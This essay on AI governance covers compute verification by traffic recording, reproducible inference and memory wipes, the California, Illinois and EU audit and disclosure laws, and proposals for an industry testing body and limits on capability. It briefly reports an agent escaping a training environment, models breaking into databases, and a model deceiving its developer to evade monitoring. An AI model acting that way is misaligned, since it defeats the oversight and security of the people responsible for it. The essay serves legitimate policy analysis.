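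Memory errors, broken equipment and faulty checking software will all cause some mismatches, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone cheated. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation, while excusing every fault would deter nobody from cheating. The two sides need to measure the ordinary error rate beforehand and agree on how to investigate mismatches, including how much more the company must reveal at each stage.

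### Measured costs and guesses

A rerun works best if it reproduces the original calculation exactly. Software can remove the rounding differences that make ordinary servers inconsistent, but it slows them down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (September 2025), from the developers of a widely used serving program, reported slowdowns mostly between 25 and 45 per cent, with an average of 34 per cent. The developers attributed most of the slowdown to unoptimised code.

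The overhead has since fallen a long way. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, reports an overhead of about 5 per cent in its own training runs, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports a minimal one. Another standard serving program, vLLM, now offers reproducible answers as an option on chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, according to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*. A company may also be able to avoid the special software by recording how it grouped the requests, so that the secure facility can repeat the arithmetic.

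Recording the traffic looks cheap by comparison. A data centre with 200,000 chips, each writing 2,000 tokens a second, would send out about 7 petabytes a day, because streaming services wrap each token in about 200 bytes of packaging. Storing 90 days of that traffic would take about $12 million of hard disks at $20 a terabyte, which is very little for a site of this size. The recorder also delays traffic by 10 to 100 milliseconds as a security measure, which few chatbot users would notice.

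The recordings are useful only if the data centre has no other way to communicate, so the site also needs physical isolation. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the necessary parts would cost less than 1 per cent as much as the monitored computers. This is an informed guess after three weeks of research. It excludes the wages of the guards and inspectors that the plan also requires, which could easily matter more at a small site.

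Some plans also call for wiping the computers' memory at intervals. A data centre used only to answer questions needs to keep little from one week to the next apart from its approved models. Training has to keep the changes it builds up in a model over a long period, and a wipe would destroy any that the company had not declared.

To check that a machine's memory has been wiped, the verifier sends the machine a starting number, which it uses to fill its memory with values that are slow to calculate. The verifier then asks for the values at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply. If the machine had kept other data at one of those locations, it could not calculate the missing value in time. In one of Amodo Design's tests, the processor could do about 41,000 steps of the calculation in a millisecond, so the engineers made each missing value take at least 65,536 steps.

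The often-quoted figure of 24 hours for a wipe is extrapolated from a test on a single disk. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports that filling one terabyte took about 1 hour 35 minutes, because the disk slowed to a small fraction of its advertised speed after the first few gigabytes. The engineers scaled that time up to the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system. Writing to several disks at once might be much faster. They estimate 43 minutes for a machine without disks, also scaled up from smaller tests.

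Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt. The table applies the percentages to the $8.5 billion. It assumes that the whole site runs in reproducible mode, that the isolation equipment wears out as fast as everything else, and that wipes happen once a week.

| Item | Size | Basis | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
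| Reproducible answers, 2025 software | 34% longer | Measured (LMSYS) | $2.9 billion |
| Reproducible training, newer software | About 5% | Measured (Thinking Machines Lab) | $425 million |
| Parts for physical isolation | Under 1% | Guess (MIRI) | Under $85 million |
| Wipe including disks | 24 hours | Scaled up from one disk (Amodo Design) | $1.2 billion |
| Wipe without disks | 43 minutes | Scaled up from tests (Amodo Design) | $36 million |

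*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* suggests that companies and governments will accept a total overhead below 10 per cent, and ideally below 1 per cent. Staying below 10 per cent looks achievable if the disks can stay outside the wiped machines, but getting below 1 per cent does not unless reproducible computing adds almost no overhead, which DeepSeek's experience suggests might be possible.

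### What is ready and what needs years

The simplest parts already exist. Stock exchanges and military networks use equipment that copies and records traffic, and a company could start Dean and Larsen's log with ordinary software. But nobody has yet shown the technical system working as a whole. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, more than 2,500 times faster. Cankaya and colleagues cite existing equipment that runs at the higher speed, and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

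Pilots were under way in August 2026. Amodo Design was building a system to record and rerun work on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, was running a test site with H100s, where a government-funded team was trying to defeat the checks and publishing the results, even bad ones.

Two surveys from July 2025 cover the wider field. *Verification for International AI Governance*, from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that states' ability to make an agreement may depend on their ability to verify it. Its proposals include "digital perimeters", boundaries around groups of computers that record a commitment for every message crossing them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* finds that states could eventually combine six largely independent approaches, including security features built into AI chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and methods that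 rely on people, such as whistleblower protection. Many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against serious attacks.

Chips that rival governments could both trust will take longest, because new AI hardware takes years to reach the market and neither side can easily prove that a finished chip contains nothing harmful. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* reports that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. It recommends giving up on the idea and instead monitoring existing data centres with equipment that engineers could install in weeks or months.

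There is a good argument for planning earlier than that. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds that security features are simpler and more cost-effective to include from the start, and sometimes cannot be added later. The paper is about protection against spies, but much of the equipment for checking what a data centre is used for would be similar. Installing it in a working data centre may mean switching the machines off. A week's shutdown of Epoch AI's model data centre would waste about $160 million, nearly twice MIRI's upper estimate for a year of isolation equipment.

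These positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because a data centre can be designed for monitoring without new chips. A builder can run the cables through one accessible room, leave space for a secure facility and put disks where they can be left out of a wipe. This costs little during construction. Companies are building data centres at a record rate, so each year of delay leaves more sites to convert later.

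### Whether proof makes restraint cheaper

Larsen and Dean claim that verified disclosures let competitors trust a company that says it is slowing down. If so, verification would reduce the competitive risk of slowing down, since a company would no longer have to fear that it was the only one doing so.

The two-developer model supports this if the firms face the same choice repeatedly. A firm that breaks an agreement gains 6 a year instead of 2 until its rival finds out and stops cooperating too. If detection takes two years, a firm keeps the agreement only if it values money next year at 82 per cent or more of money today. The threshold falls to 67 per cent if detection takes a year, and to about 20 per cent, which nearly any business would meet, if it takes three months. Fortnightly reports are therefore much more valuable than annual ones, even if the audit takes a few weeks.

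The calculation assumes that a cheat's advantage ends when the rival responds. In AI research it might not, because a better model can help to build the next one. A three-month lead could therefore keep growing after everybody knows about it. A firm that fears this will want penalties as well as prompt detection.

Accurate information can also encourage a race. If a company's report shows that it devotes 64 per cent of its computing to capabilities research, a competitor at 50 per cent may decide to catch up. Disclosure helps when firms have agreed on a limit or would like to, but may otherwise do harm. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice, so it is hard to say what the reports should prove. Simple rules would also be cheaper to check. One option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary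 pause during which companies could use their computers only to run models, so an auditor would not have to decide which research projects count.

The restriction costs a company much more than the checking does. In Dean and Larsen's example, the share of the company's computing used for capabilities research falls by 46 percentage points, while reproducible calculations and isolation take up perhaps 5 or 6 points. The share that serves customers rises from 21 to 52 per cent, so the company can recover some of the loss by selling the extra capacity. But if every developer offered customers two and a half times as much capacity at once, prices would probably fall.

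Developers outside the agreement are the hardest problem. Cankaya and colleagues cite an interview in which Vice-President JD Vance, asked whether the United States might pause dangerous AI development, said he did not know, because China might carry on. Reports from American companies would not address that worry, and recording traffic would help only if China let somebody install the recorders. Undeclared data centres would also remain a problem, and intelligence services are better placed to find them than any device inside a declared one.

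Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States could slow down anyway and keep its lead, because it has about nine times as much AI computing as China. If American companies cut capabilities research to 20 per cent of their computing while Chinese companies kept it at 66 per cent, the United States would still use about 2.7 times as much computing for that research as China. That lead would disappear if China pooled its computing and the United States did not, an objection Parrack also considers. If American computing were split evenly among three firms, each would do slightly less capabilities research than the combined Chinese effort.

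## Audit and disclosure laws in California, Illinois and the European Union

A law can bind every developer that sells in a market, including those that would decline to join a voluntary agreement. California requires frontier developers to publish their safety plans. Illinois will also make them pay an outside auditor to check whether they follow those plans, and the European Union has a regulator that can demand access to their models. The three laws differ a good deal in how much they cost companies and how hard they are to evade.

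### California's published plans

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

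Such a company must publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does if the model could, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a regular summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody's life is in immediate danger.

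The law sets no minimum standard for the framework. It fines companies for breaking their own promises, so a company can lower its risk of a fine by promising less. An official analysis for the California State Assembly calls the approach "very light-touch". Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law produces statements of intention rather than verified compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) makes the same criticism, noting that enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General.

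The same features keep the cost of complying with the law low. A company may redact trade secrets if it describes what it removed and why, and keeps the unredacted original for five years. The public cannot use records requests to obtain incident reports. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the system cards that developers already publish with their models can count as compliance. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, though not all did so consistently.

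A year after SB 53 passed, the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, examined the law in *Trust but Verify* (2026), whose lead writer is Scott Singer. The report describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy and says it has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. It also says California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The report is mainly a guide for officials rather than a study of the law's results. Some contributors have since joined the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic or OpenAI, so they know the subject well but are not detached observers.

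The concern about incidents stems partly from how SB 53 defines them. *Trust but Verify* notes that models have exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. Under SB 53, an incident generally counts as critical only if it causes death or injury, or a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if it materially increases the risk of such a disaster. If a model broke into a database and copied some records, the developer would usually not have to report it to California under this definition.

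### The auditor that Illinois adds

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring an annual independent audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies California's definitions and thresholds almost word for word. From 1 January 2027, large developers must file a statement identifying themselves and their owners, and pay a share of the state's costs of running the scheme. The duties to publish a framework and have it audited start a year later.

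The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including its own framework, and assesses the company's internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to test the model. A company that perfectly follows a weak framework could therefore get a good report.

Developers must give the auditor everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what they publish, but they may require the auditor to read the material on their premises and forbid it to take notes or copies. These restrictions make disclosure much less risky for the developer, but they also make the audit harder to check afterwards. A cryptographic commitment would help. The auditor could leave with a short code for each document it read, and a court could later use the codes to confirm that the developer had produced the same documents. The law doesn't mention this, and a developer could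 probably refuse it.

The company has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It cannot make the auditor's fee depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. But the company still chooses the auditor and can hire a more lenient one the next year. Illinois requires auditors to have demonstrated competence but does not license them.

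The clause in SB 315 that comes closest to verification technology requires companies to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would let researchers compare many companies' claims automatically, but it wouldn't show whether the claims were true.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald, and only five senators voted against it. Lawyers disagree about how well the state laws fit together. Levi and colleagues warn of an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three states have in effect created a national standard. For California and Illinois, "national standard" seems closer to the texts, because a company can usually follow the stricter rule where the two laws differ. For example, a company that reports every incident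 within Illinois's 72 hours would also meet California's 15-day deadline.

### Europe's regulator and its code

The EU's AI Act covers more companies. Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* sets out. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and sets no minimum revenue for providers.

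A provider can show that it meets these duties by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which requires signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate each such model. A company may skip this if the model is no riskier than one it has already shown to be acceptable, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The suggested search method is a public call open for 20 business days. Signatories also promise not to store or analyse the evaluators' questions and the model's answers without permission. A double-blind test of the kind OpenMined has tried could prove that a developer kept this promise, but the code's appendix on outside evaluators doesn't require proof.

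Of these texts, only the Code calls for any of the main technologies in the earlier cases by name. Signatories are to adopt confidential computing "as appropriate", with attested trusted execution environments, to protect unreleased weights while in use. The wording gives companies considerable discretion, and the measure protects the developer's weights rather than its customers' messages.

The duties began on 2 August 2025 and enforcement began a year later. The Commission's AI Office can request information, examine a model, require a company to reduce a risk, or have the model withdrawn from the market. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the office's evaluations can include access to source code. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office prefers to start with technical compliance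 dialogues and will use its formal powers where these are not enough.

| | California | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties |
| Revenue needed for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Outside check | None required | Yearly audit of compliance | Outside evaluators under the Code; the AI Office can also examine models |
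| Start | January 2026 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Technology named | None | Machine-readable summaries | Confidential computing, "as appropriate" |

The laws in California, Illinois and the European Union don't require developers to prove anything with cryptography or differential privacy, and they don't lower a company's fees for doing so. The EU does offer a modest reward for good conduct in general, since the European Commission's *Article 101* requires officials setting a fine to consider commitments a company has made under the Code. The duty to mark AI-generated content is a separate part of the Act.

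### Compliance beside the cost of training

The American statutes include no estimate of what compliance costs a developer. To give a rough sense of scale, a company would spend $25 million a year if it employed 30 people on compliance at $500,000 each, paid auditors and outside evaluators $5 million, and used $5 million of computing for tests.

Training a model at the American threshold costs several times as much as compliance. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second but in practice reaches perhaps 40 per cent of that, so 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, they cost $140 million, excluding staff, failed runs and earlier experiments. A run ten times as large would cost $1.4 billion. Compliance would equal 18 per cent of the cost of the smaller run and less than 2 per cent of the cost of the larger one.

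Revenue is a better measure, because a company pays for compliance every year and may train several models. $25 million is 0.25 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, and 5 per cent for one with $500 million, the level at which the main American duties start. The law adds less than this for companies that already publish frameworks and test their models, as the leading ones do. Their main new expenses are the auditor that Illinois requires and the staff who answer the auditor's questions.

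Companies may also waste some of the money they spend on compliance. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei draws on his experience as Anthropic's chief executive to argue that a rigid list of safety requirements would very likely miss some of the largest risks, while unimportant requirements took up 95 per cent of the compliance effort. A company can rewrite its own policy when this happens, but a legislature takes much longer to change a law. He gives this as a reason for having started with transparency laws. SB 53 avoids much of the problem by letting companies write their own frameworks, which is also why its critics think it is too weak.

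### Nineteen days without two models

The state laws hardly delay a release. A company in California can publish its report on the day it launches the model. Complying with the European Code takes longer because signatories must confirm their framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market and allow at least 20 business days for most evaluations. In the United States, the federal government has caused the clearest measured delay.

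In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models for up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, presumably Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

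If a model brings in $10 billion a year, withdrawing it for nineteen days would lose its developer about $520 million of sales, or roughly 20 times the yearly compliance bill estimated above. Anthropic's actual loss was probably smaller, because many customers could go back to an older Claude model. But a model earns most while it is the newest. Anthropic was already announcing terms for Fable 5.1 by 1 September, so the withdrawal may have taken up more than a fifth of Fable 5's time as the company's latest general model.

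A withdrawal is also harder to manage than a fixed wait. A company that knows it must give the government 30 days can use that time for its own final tests, and its customers have not yet built anything on the new model. Anthropic's customers lost access to the models after three days.

The order to withdraw applied only to Anthropic. Like the lone adopter in the two-developer model, Anthropic stood to lose the business *d* to any rival still on the market. A 30-day wait for every company would cost each some revenue but would change their relative positions much less. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether companies now face the same wait. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

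Amodei welcomed the executive order as a step towards a larger role for government and wants Congress to go further. He proposes mandatory testing by a qualified third party for every model above a computing threshold, and would let the government block any model that poses unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research. He also wants protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's experience that month shows why a company that supports testing would still ask for that protection.

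### Whether a common duty removes the disadvantage

A developer that adopts a verification measure alone can lose customers to rivals that don't. As with watermarks in Europe, a law can prevent this loss by requiring every developer to adopt the measure, but only if it covers all the serious rivals, someone detects violations, and the expected penalty exceeds what a company gains by breaking the law.

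The laws cover many developers but have gaps. California's law does not exempt foreign companies, and the AI Act binds any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, compares the practice of eight developers, three of them Chinese, with the Code's rules on outside evaluation. But California would find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets in the United States. A developer that uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below California's threshold, has no duties under the state's law, even if its model performs nearly as well as one above the threshold. A developer with a larger model but less than $500 million in revenue has to publish a short report and disclose incidents, but the law's civil penalty for failing to do so applies only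 to large developers.

Open-weight models create another gap. California treats publishing the weights as deployment, so the publisher must issue a report. Other companies can then download the weights, change them and sell access, but California does not count these companies as frontier developers unless they use more than 10²⁶ operations themselves. A customer could therefore buy access to a foreign open-weight model from a local hosting company that might not be answerable to the state, and in practice the original developer might not be either.

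These gaps matter less than they seem for a law that only requires disclosure. If compliance costs a developer 0.25 per cent of its revenue, it could recover the cost by raising the price of a $20 subscription by five cents. Hardly anybody would switch to a rival the law doesn't cover to save five cents. Disclosure also doesn't add a watermark or make the product worse. The gaps become important when a rule delays a model by weeks or lowers its quality, because customers then have a reason to switch. So I think a state can regulate disclosure on its own but would have trouble imposing long pre-release tests unless other governments did the same.

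Anybody can see that a framework, a model report or an audit summary is missing from a company's website, but it is much harder to discover that a published report leaves out a dangerous test result. California relies on employees to reveal such omissions, and it forbids frontier developers to punish staff who report serious dangers to the authorities. But the new protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a false statement would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

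Illinois's auditor will have a better chance of finding such an omission, since it can read the unredacted records. The auditor will still have to trust that the developer sells the same model it tested, unless the developer backs its test report with a commitment and attestation. Europe has the most ways to detect a breach. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes separate channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on another developer's model. Those companies are useful because they test the models constantly and lose money when a developer misleads them. The AI Office can also evaluate the model.

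The penalties differ far more than the duties do. If a large developer refused to pay $5 million a year for the Illinois audit, it would avoid $25 million in audit costs over five years. Its fines would total at most $13 million if each missed audit counted as one violation ($1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the next four). A court might count the missing audit report as another violation each year, which could raise the fines to $28 million. Even though the state would certainly notice the refusal, the company would then have little financial reason to prefer either option. A developer that fails to file its ownership statement risks only $1,000 a day, plus the fees it owes.

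SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, would have set much larger fines, based on the cost of the computing used to train the model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives the rates as 10 per cent for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model that cost $140 million to train, the fines would have been $14 million and $42 million.

European fines are large enough to deter companies from skimping on compliance. A company with $20 billion in turnover can be fined up to $600 million. If compliance costs $25 million, breaking the rules saves money on average only if the chance of a full fine is below about 4 per cent. Actual fines will often be lower than the maximum, and regulators' preference for dialogue gives companies a chance to correct a fault before they are fined. Even so, a company would have to be very unlikely to be caught for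 a breach to be worth the financial risk.

The comparison changes if breaking the rules lets a company release its model earlier. A model that earns $10 billion a year brings in over $800 million in an extra month of sales, more than the maximum fine in this example. The power to take a model off the market then matters more than the fine, because it removes the gain. The AI Office has that power, but SB 53 does not give it to California. The US government has shown that it can get the same result through export controls.

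Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic probably have a stronger reason than the fine to obey the state laws, because they sell to banks and government departments, which would ask why a supplier had refused an audit. A developer that makes its money from advertising or from consumers abroad has less to fear from such questions.

### Who can afford to comply

Opponents say that these laws protect the large companies that support them. Writing a framework or hiring an auditor costs a small company as much as a large one, so the expense is a greater burden for the small company. In October 2025 David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", or using regulation to hold back competitors, and of damaging start-ups by encouraging state laws.

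Amodei replied in a public statement that month that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had supported the exemption to protect start-ups. The law's text largely supports his account. A company below that level does not need a framework, quarterly summaries or an anonymous reporting system. If it trains a model above the compute threshold, it must still publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A start-up that builds its product on someone else's model has no duties under the law.

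Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz acknowledged that SB 53 makes some allowance for start-ups. His main objection was that it encourages every state to write its own rules, and that small companies lack the resources to follow 50 different sets. So far the states have mostly copied one another, including the exemption for start-ups. That weakens his objection, but nothing obliges the next state to use the same thresholds.

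A developer whose revenue rises from $490 million to $510 million takes on all the duties of a large developer. If those duties cost $25 million, they cost more than the $20 million in added revenue. Illinois gives a newly qualifying company at least 90 days before its first audit duty begins. California and Illinois both count affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory controlled by a large company gets no exemption. The computing threshold will also cover more companies as chips improve, since a training run that costs $140 million today might cost a quarter of that in a few years. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

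This criticism applies more strongly to the European rules. A start-up that trains a model with 10²⁵ operations might spend $14 million on computing, and it faces the full set of systemic-risk duties whatever its revenue. Under the Code, small companies should have simpler ways to comply where this is proportionate, may be exempt from some reporting, and can ask the AI Office for help finding evaluators, but they are not exempt from evaluation. If evaluation cost even $5 million, it would add more than a third to the $14 million spent on computing.

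Amodei's newer proposal may raise the same problem in the United States. His essay sets a computing threshold for mandatory testing but doesn't mention a minimum revenue. This is reasonable for safety, because a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's. But a month's delay would hurt a start-up with one product and a year of funding much more than it hurt Anthropic in June, when Anthropic still had older models to sell.

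## The proposed industry standards body and common limits on progress

If a single state required a month of testing, it could drive customers to developers outside its reach. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a national body that could impose the same wait on every leading developer. By December OpenAI and Anthropic were also discussing common limits on how capable their models may become, and each had published figures that AI companies normally keep secret.

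### Who would run the tests and who would pay

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, models the proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. The new body would write the tests and work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to run those related to national security. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The industry would probably provide most of the funding, since the body would need a lot of computing power and salaries high enough to attract leading researchers.

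The body would cover a company if one of its models passed certain thresholds on regularly updated benchmarks. The laws in California, Illinois and the European Union use counts of arithmetic operations instead, a method that may be going out of date. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The American laws set their threshold at 10²⁶, so a law of this kind could miss a leading model, depending on which operations it counts.

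Membership would be voluntary at first, and developers would share each model up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. This requirement could also apply to foreign and open-weight models, but models below the thresholds would be exempt. Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

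Hassabis wanted the body working within months. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he hoped for a start "before year-end" and had already briefed the Trump administration and rival companies. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a Bloomberg report, published three days after his essay, that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. In September, CNN reported that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) relays that report and attributes the talks to Hassabis's essay. OpenAI's 30 November proposal for common limits still named nobody to check compliance, so the body was probably not ready to do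 it.

The heads of the three companies want different regulators. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release from its first day, while OpenAI's Sam Altman prefers an American-led international forum similar to the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate.

OpenAI also backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that was still only a proposal in mid-September. According to Politico, as summarised by Rubio-Licht, the bill would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development work.

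Without waiting for the bill, Amodei committed Anthropic that month to giving outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, who warned that such access remains "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until the companies settle and publish the terms.

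### How one standard could lower the cost

A shared test saves money if many buyers and regulators accept it. Suppose five developers each have to take a separate $1 million test for each of eight customers and regulators, for a total of $40 million. If all eight instead accept a single, more thorough test that costs each developer $3 million, the total falls to $15 million. But if the European Commission or a large bank still insists on its own evaluation, developers pay for that on top of the shared test.

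Developers could also share tools that each now builds alone. Hassabis wants the body to write tests the companies have never seen, so that nobody can train a model to pass them. He also wants it to support a market of outside auditors. Small companies would gain most, because writing a good test for biological weapons costs them as much as it costs Google. At first, however, the body would consult the frontier developers as it developed its tests, so they would know more about the questions than a newcomer would.

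In September, Elon Musk suggested a cheaper arrangement in which the leading American companies and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" would test one another's models. Rivals have the skill and a strong motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them, and the testing would show them what a competitor was about to release.

The largest saving might come from knowing what rivals are doing. In the two-developer model, if customers respond to a firm adopting a safeguard alone by buying less AI, the firms are in a stag hunt, and each will adopt the safeguard if it has proof that the other has. A voluntary body could be enough in that case. If the customers move to the rival instead, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round a firm won't adopt the safeguard even with that proof. The body would then need the power to punish firms that refuse.

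### What FINRA has that a voluntary body would lack

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation funded by its members' fees. Its work includes writing and enforcing rules, licensing securities professionals and watching the markets for manipulation (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). Its power comes from federal law, which requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association. For most of these firms FINRA is the only choice, so a firm that FINRA expels loses its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments.

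A voluntary AI body could expel a developer but could not stop it from selling the same models. A developer could also leave just before a test it expected to fail, or stop paying and let the remaining members cover the cost. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. She warns that testing may become "a checkbox exercise" and wants an obligation to fix faults and a clear division of responsibilities to prevent this.

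Customers could partly make up for the body's lack of power by refusing to buy uncertified models, as they do with electrical goods. Hassabis also expects the title "Frontier Lab" to carry prestige. Neither incentive would matter much to a company that failed the test just as it was about to release the best model on the market.

A body funded by the companies it tests also needs outside oversight. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that people already distrust some evaluators because they have close ties to the industry and share investors and funders with it. FINRA has a similar conflict of interest, but the SEC supervises it. Hassabis's proposal includes federal oversight, but a body that the companies set up among themselves would have it only if the government agreed.

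### OpenAI's proposed yardstick

A standard for testing finished models does not limit how fast developers build the next ones. In September, several leading developers said that building models as fast as possible was itself too dangerous. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that his essay appeared three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for a slower pace within days. Altman said he did not mean stopping, but that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

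OpenAI says it unilaterally suspended work on its strongest models in September, "at a real competitive cost", because an agent had escaped from a closed training environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports this as part of the company's argument that careful developers need shared rules to avoid falling behind. OpenAI has not put a figure on the loss.

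Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed those rules on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The proposal leaves open where the first limit should be and what would happen to a company that broke it.

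The suggested measure is how well a model predicts text. A model's log-perplexity, or loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. If a model gives two successive correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39)/2, or 1.04. Perplexity, which rises and falls with loss, is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 2.8, so the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

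Pachocki (2026) argued for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November and published OpenAI's own results. He argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict a very large collection of text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes him as expecting further transformative abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki wants developers to stop at an agreed point until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning.

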